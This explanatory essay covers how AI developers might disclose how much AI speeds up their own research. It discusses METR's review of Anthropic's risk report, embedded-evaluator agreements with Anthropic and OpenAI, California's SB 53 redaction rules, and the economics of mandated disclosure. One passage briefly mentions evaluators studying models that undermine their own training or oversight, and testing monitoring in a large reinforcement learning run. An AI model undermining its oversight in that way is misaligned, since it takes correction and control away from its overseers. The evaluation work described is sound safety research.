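The public loses more from a delay when research is moving quickly. With a six-month delay, readers in August would have seen that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's research, when the current figure was 26%. Even a short lag can matter. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of the company's second risk report, notes that it covers February to July. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the risk report's information stops at 15 July, about a month before publication, and thinks a lag like that would have seemed fine a year earlier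 but is now quite long.

### Averages across the industry

Several developers could give their multipliers to a third party that publishes only the average. If N developers contribute, and their multipliers are independent and equally uncertain, the average removes 1/N of an outsider's uncertainty about any one multiplier. A contributor learns more because it can subtract its own multiplier, which lets it remove 1/(N − 1) of its uncertainty about each of the others.

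| Contributors | Uncertainty removed for the public | Uncertainty removed for a contributing rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 33% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% |

Few companies train the largest models, so an industry average would protect each of them less than an average usually does. If the damage is proportional to what rivals learn, contributing to an average of four companies' figures costs a developer $2 billion instead of $6 billion. If three of the four later publish their own figures, anyone can calculate the fourth company's figure from the average.

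The average also hides the highest speedup, which may be what the public most wants to know. The four developers in the unraveling example, at 2.8x, 1.5x, 1.1x and 1.0x, average 1.6x. Someone worried about one company pulling far ahead would learn more from the 2.8x figure, even if the developer weren't named.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR tried pooling a different kind of information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let it test internal models and review private evidence about the risk of AI agents causing harm inside the companies. Each company got a private report. METR says the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. It also warns that it did not design this pilot to provide robust accountability.

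### Reports that only the government reads

A confidential report to a government keeps the figure from rivals unless it leaks. If the chance of a leak is 5%, a $6 billion cost falls to an expected $0.3 billion. But investors don't see the figure either, so the developer gains nothing from them by reporting and needs another reason to do it, such as a legal duty or a wish for good relations with officials. A developer just above a regulatory threshold may also be more worried about the regulator seeing the figure than about competitors seeing it.

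California has a channel of this kind. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

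The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a public records request. Under an earlier version of the bill, developers would have had to publish such assessments. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the change to confidential summaries was one of several made to address opponents' concerns. The public now has to rely on officials to understand the summaries and act on them.

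### What METR found in Anthropic's evidence

An outside reviewer can give the public more than a confidential report does, because the reviewer can read the private evidence and publish a verdict on it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an example. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field.

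METR received a private supplement with an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research, and the questions from a staff survey. It could also draw on an earlier review, in which Anthropic had shown it five passages missing from the public version of another report and answered more than two dozen questions. But METR did not see everything; for example, it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with some survey respondents.

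Anthropic's argument relied mainly on the survey, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most skeptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% and at 1% would have given the same answer. A range can therefore be too wide to support a conclusion, even when the reader has every answer. METR recommended adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

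METR also thought the survey might have nudged people toward low answers. The introduction described the survey as a main input in deciding whether a stricter safety level applied, and the key question sat under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 first gave a different answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. METR had no reason to think these conversations put strong pressure on them, but noted that employees may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey.

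The private evidence let METR find one clear error that a reader of the public report could hardly have noticed. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". It dropped the objection from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

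METR's larger objection was to Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate AI research, but METR's concern was that AI could speed up research dramatically before reaching that point. Progress could become much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other dangerous fields. METR found this plausible but thought it needed an explicit argument.

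METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the February report alone. If METR had published only its conclusion, the public would have taken this as support for Anthropic's evidence.

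More openness would not have fixed this case, because the main evidence was itself weak. Anthropic requested no redactions from METR's review, though it had the right to veto the whole review. METR hopes to remove that right from future agreements. In METR's November report on Anthropic's speedup, the problem was instead that Anthropic had redacted most of the informative evidence.

A reviewer also depends on the developer's honesty. In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) read the redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI. But METR had to take many claims on good faith, and said that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Inside access should make a review harder to game, because an evaluator can look for evidence that the developer did not think or want to provide.

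### Where the embedded-evaluator commitments stand

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of its employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely done this for one team, while OpenAI had agreed to narrower pilots.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-level access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those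 in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* give the terms of one agreement. Mowshowitz quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

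| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI chooses the staff; Apollo can suggest people |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
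| What evaluators can say about removals | What kind of material it was, and whether they agree | How the removals affect their conclusions |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. This rule would matter a great deal in a study of research speed, since much of what a developer's researchers know about its techniques is not written down.

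Mowshowitz welcomes the OpenAI agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. Apollo will look for models that undermine their own training or oversight, METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and test its monitoring, and Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well the company's alignment tests work. None of these projects is a study of how much AI accelerates OpenAI's research.

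Anthropic's terms are more generous, but outsiders can't easily judge their limits. METR's speedup report came out three weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic's redactions from it went beyond the three categories in the table. Either the full list is longer or other terms applied to that report.

Outsiders who can't see the evidence must trust the evaluator's verdict, and they have less reason to do so if the evaluator has other business with the company to lose. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

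### How required reports change what firms volunteer

A legal duty to publish one figure can change what a developer volunteers about other figures. In *Strategic Accounting Choice*, Dye considered what happens when regulators change mandatory reports, require consistent accounting methods, or ask for more detail. He argued that the effects depend critically on why a firm prefers one reporting method to another. A firm that is protecting secrets will consider what rivals could work out from each required figure.

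In Dye's later theory, firms withhold harmless facts because rivals can use them to estimate harmful ones. The theory implies that a mandate can either increase or reduce voluntary disclosure. The example of a developer with a known gain and a secret gain illustrates this, but its numbers are invented, and applying the theory to speedup mandates is an inference.

Suppose first that a law requires every developer to publish its gain from widely available tools. This has the same effect as the sales team's study in that example, because rivals can subtract the known gain from any published total. The share of developers hiding their total rises from 30% to 60%. The law therefore makes developers publish a harmless figure, but more developers withhold the total, which is more useful.

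Now suppose the law requires developers to disclose the total instead. Rivals can use it to resolve half their uncertainty about the secret gain, so revealing the rest costs only $3 billion more. If investors pay $20 billion for each 1.0 of secret gain, and a developer can only reveal that gain or say nothing, Verrecchia's equation implies that about 91% of developers keep it private without the mandate and about 73% with it. The mandate encourages more developers to disclose the gain voluntarily because they have less left to protect.

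Regulators would therefore need to think about which figures rivals could combine. The safest-looking figure can be the wrong one to require.

### Who has proposed a duty to publish

OpenAI wants the law to require it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. It does not list the figures a company would have to publish. It calls its own measurements preliminary and hopes they will help the field agree on shared standards.

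A company may have reason to ask for such a duty, even though in the flat example a duty to publish lowers the average price of a developer by $3.6 billion, as a binding promise would. A developer at 3.0x is worth $24 billion with or without the duty, because it would have published voluntarily, and the duty also gives it its rivals' figures. OpenAI already publishes measures of activity, so a law that accepted such measures would place little extra burden on it.

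A slow developer loses the most from mandatory disclosure. With a speedup of 1.1x, its price falls from $16 billion to $5 billion. Investors correcting their overvaluation account for $5 billion of the drop, and only the other $6 billion is proprietary cost. Lawmakers should therefore be careful when a company says a mandate would expose its secrets, since it may also want to keep investors from learning that it is slow.

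*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sets out options without choosing one. Companies could give detailed, sensitive information to the government and more general information to the public. The government could get the detailed information through existing voluntary partnerships, or compel companies to provide it under laws such as the Defense Production Act. Participants generally supported more transparency but disagreed on how much of it should be compulsory.

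Toner and colleagues count measurements of the pace of research progress, along with researchers' own impressions, among the indicators they consider valuable and fairly easy to collect. Outside reviewers could use similar figures. METR suggested that Anthropic track the efficiency of its algorithms and its spending on research inputs, which Chan and colleagues rate as no more than moderately sensitive.

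### What SB 53 lets developers redact

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, summaries of the risk assessments carried out under that framework. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could comply without disclosing a speedup figure, although one could appear in an assessment if the developer's own framework called for it.

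The redaction rule is still a useful model for a law that did require speedup figures. It lets a developer remove information from the documents it publishes when this is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

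The rule has no exception for embarrassment, but it does not require a developer to show anyone the unredacted text. The legislature dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. That fine is trivial next to the billions at stake in the flat example, so the law's force would have to come mainly from the publicity of a lawsuit, which only the state's Attorney General can bring.

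SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements, but only about catastrophic risk and the developer's compliance with its framework. The ban should help readers trust what developers publish on these subjects, but it would probably not cover an inflated speedup figure in an investor presentation.

### How a flagged redaction differs from silence

A developer may be silent because it has no figure to report. In the version of the flat example where a quarter of developers have never measured their speedup, investors take silence to mean a speedup of about 1.8x, and developers with speedups up to about 2.4x stay silent. If a developer must mark where it removed a figure, readers know that the figure exists. Investors then value the developer at $16 billion, as they would a silent developer known to have a figure, and the threshold for publishing returns to 2.2x.

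Readers can learn much more from a stated reason for redacting a figure, provided someone checks it. Suppose rivals would learn nothing useful from a multiplier below 2x, so only developers above 2x can lawfully claim a trade secret. Those below 2x have to publish, which costs them nothing. Investors then know that a redacted figure lies between 2x and 3x, and they value a developer that redacts at $25 billion. Even a 3.0x developer would be valued at only $24 billion if it published, so every developer above 2x redacts. Readers take silence as bad news, but they take a redaction as good news because it shows that the multiplier is above 2x.

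Rivals can see the redaction mark too. If their learning that a figure is above 2x costs the developer $3 billion, the redaction costs the developer as much as the claim "above 2x" did in the earlier example, and gives investors the same information. Developers with figures above 2.6x then publish them exactly, as in that example.

None of these measures works if a slow developer can redact its figure without being caught. Under SB 53, readers would usually have only the developer's word that a redaction was justified. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions is a stronger check, because METR has seen the information and can dispute the reason for removing it.

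### Private cost and social cost

As Smith noted, a developer's loss from publishing is not necessarily a loss to society. If publishing costs the developer $6 billion, but rivals use the information to earn an extra $4 billion and customers gain $1 billion from lower prices, society loses only $1 billion. If customers gain $3 billion instead, society gains $1 billion overall.

This arithmetic leaves out the cost of discovering the secret. Suppose a technique costs $5 billion to develop and earns its developer $8 billion if it stays private, but only $2 billion if a law forces the developer to publish it. A developer that expects this law to apply won't start the project, so rivals and customers get nothing. The argument is much weaker for an aggregate multiplier, which doesn't show rivals how to copy anything, and few developers would give up a faster way of working to avoid reporting one.

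The private cost can also be too low. If a rival responds to a high multiplier by hurrying and skipping safety tests, the public bears most of the added risk, and the publisher has no financial reason to count it. In Gan's model, rivals do not always speed up, so the size of this harm is uncertain, and publishing the figure might even reduce the risk.

Secrecy also poses a risk to the public. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which research speeds up enormously inside companies but outsiders see few effects until the resulting systems suddenly have a large impact. Governments and the public would benefit from early warning, but they don't pay the developer for it. A developer that weighs only its share price against its proprietary cost will therefore publish too little whenever the value of the warning exceeds any harm from a faster race.

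### For and against a mandate

The main argument for a mandate is that lowering proprietary costs may not be enough to fix the gaps in voluntary reporting. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little incentive to collect the data, may consider it sensitive once they have it, and may share it selectively to attract investment. Lower proprietary costs help only with the sensitivity. A duty to measure and report would address the other two problems, and would show whether companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have a multiplier at all.

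The duty would have to cover measuring as well as publishing. If a law required developers to publish only the multipliers they had already calculated, a developer in the flat example would be worth $20 billion if it was known not to have one, and $14 billion on average if it calculated and published one. Developers would therefore be worth $6 billion more on average if they avoided measuring their speedup, or at least avoided combining their surveys and logs into a single number.

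Mandates may reduce what officials already learn informally. Some participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could give company lawyers more say over what is shared, and suggest using informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where possible. Their concern is reasonable, but informal sharing does little for the public, and a company can stop it when the information becomes awkward.

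Rigid definitions are probably the more serious problem. A law written when AI mostly helped with coding might have required companies to report the share of code that AI writes, which is now a poor measure of research speed. If the law required a multiplier instead, companies would still have to choose a baseline, and METR's estimate and Anthropic's policy threshold already use different ones. Lawmakers could let an agency update the definitions. SB 53 does this in a limited way by having California's Department of Technology recommend changes each year to which models and developers the law covers.

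Better data might not settle the dispute among experts over whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. The two sides make different assumptions about how research works, and Toner and colleagues caution that both may be able to fit new figures into their own view. That weakens the case for requiring developers to disclose commercially sensitive details such as techniques. The case for disclosing a rough total is less affected, since a total could be worth having even if it only showed that one developer's research had suddenly become much faster.
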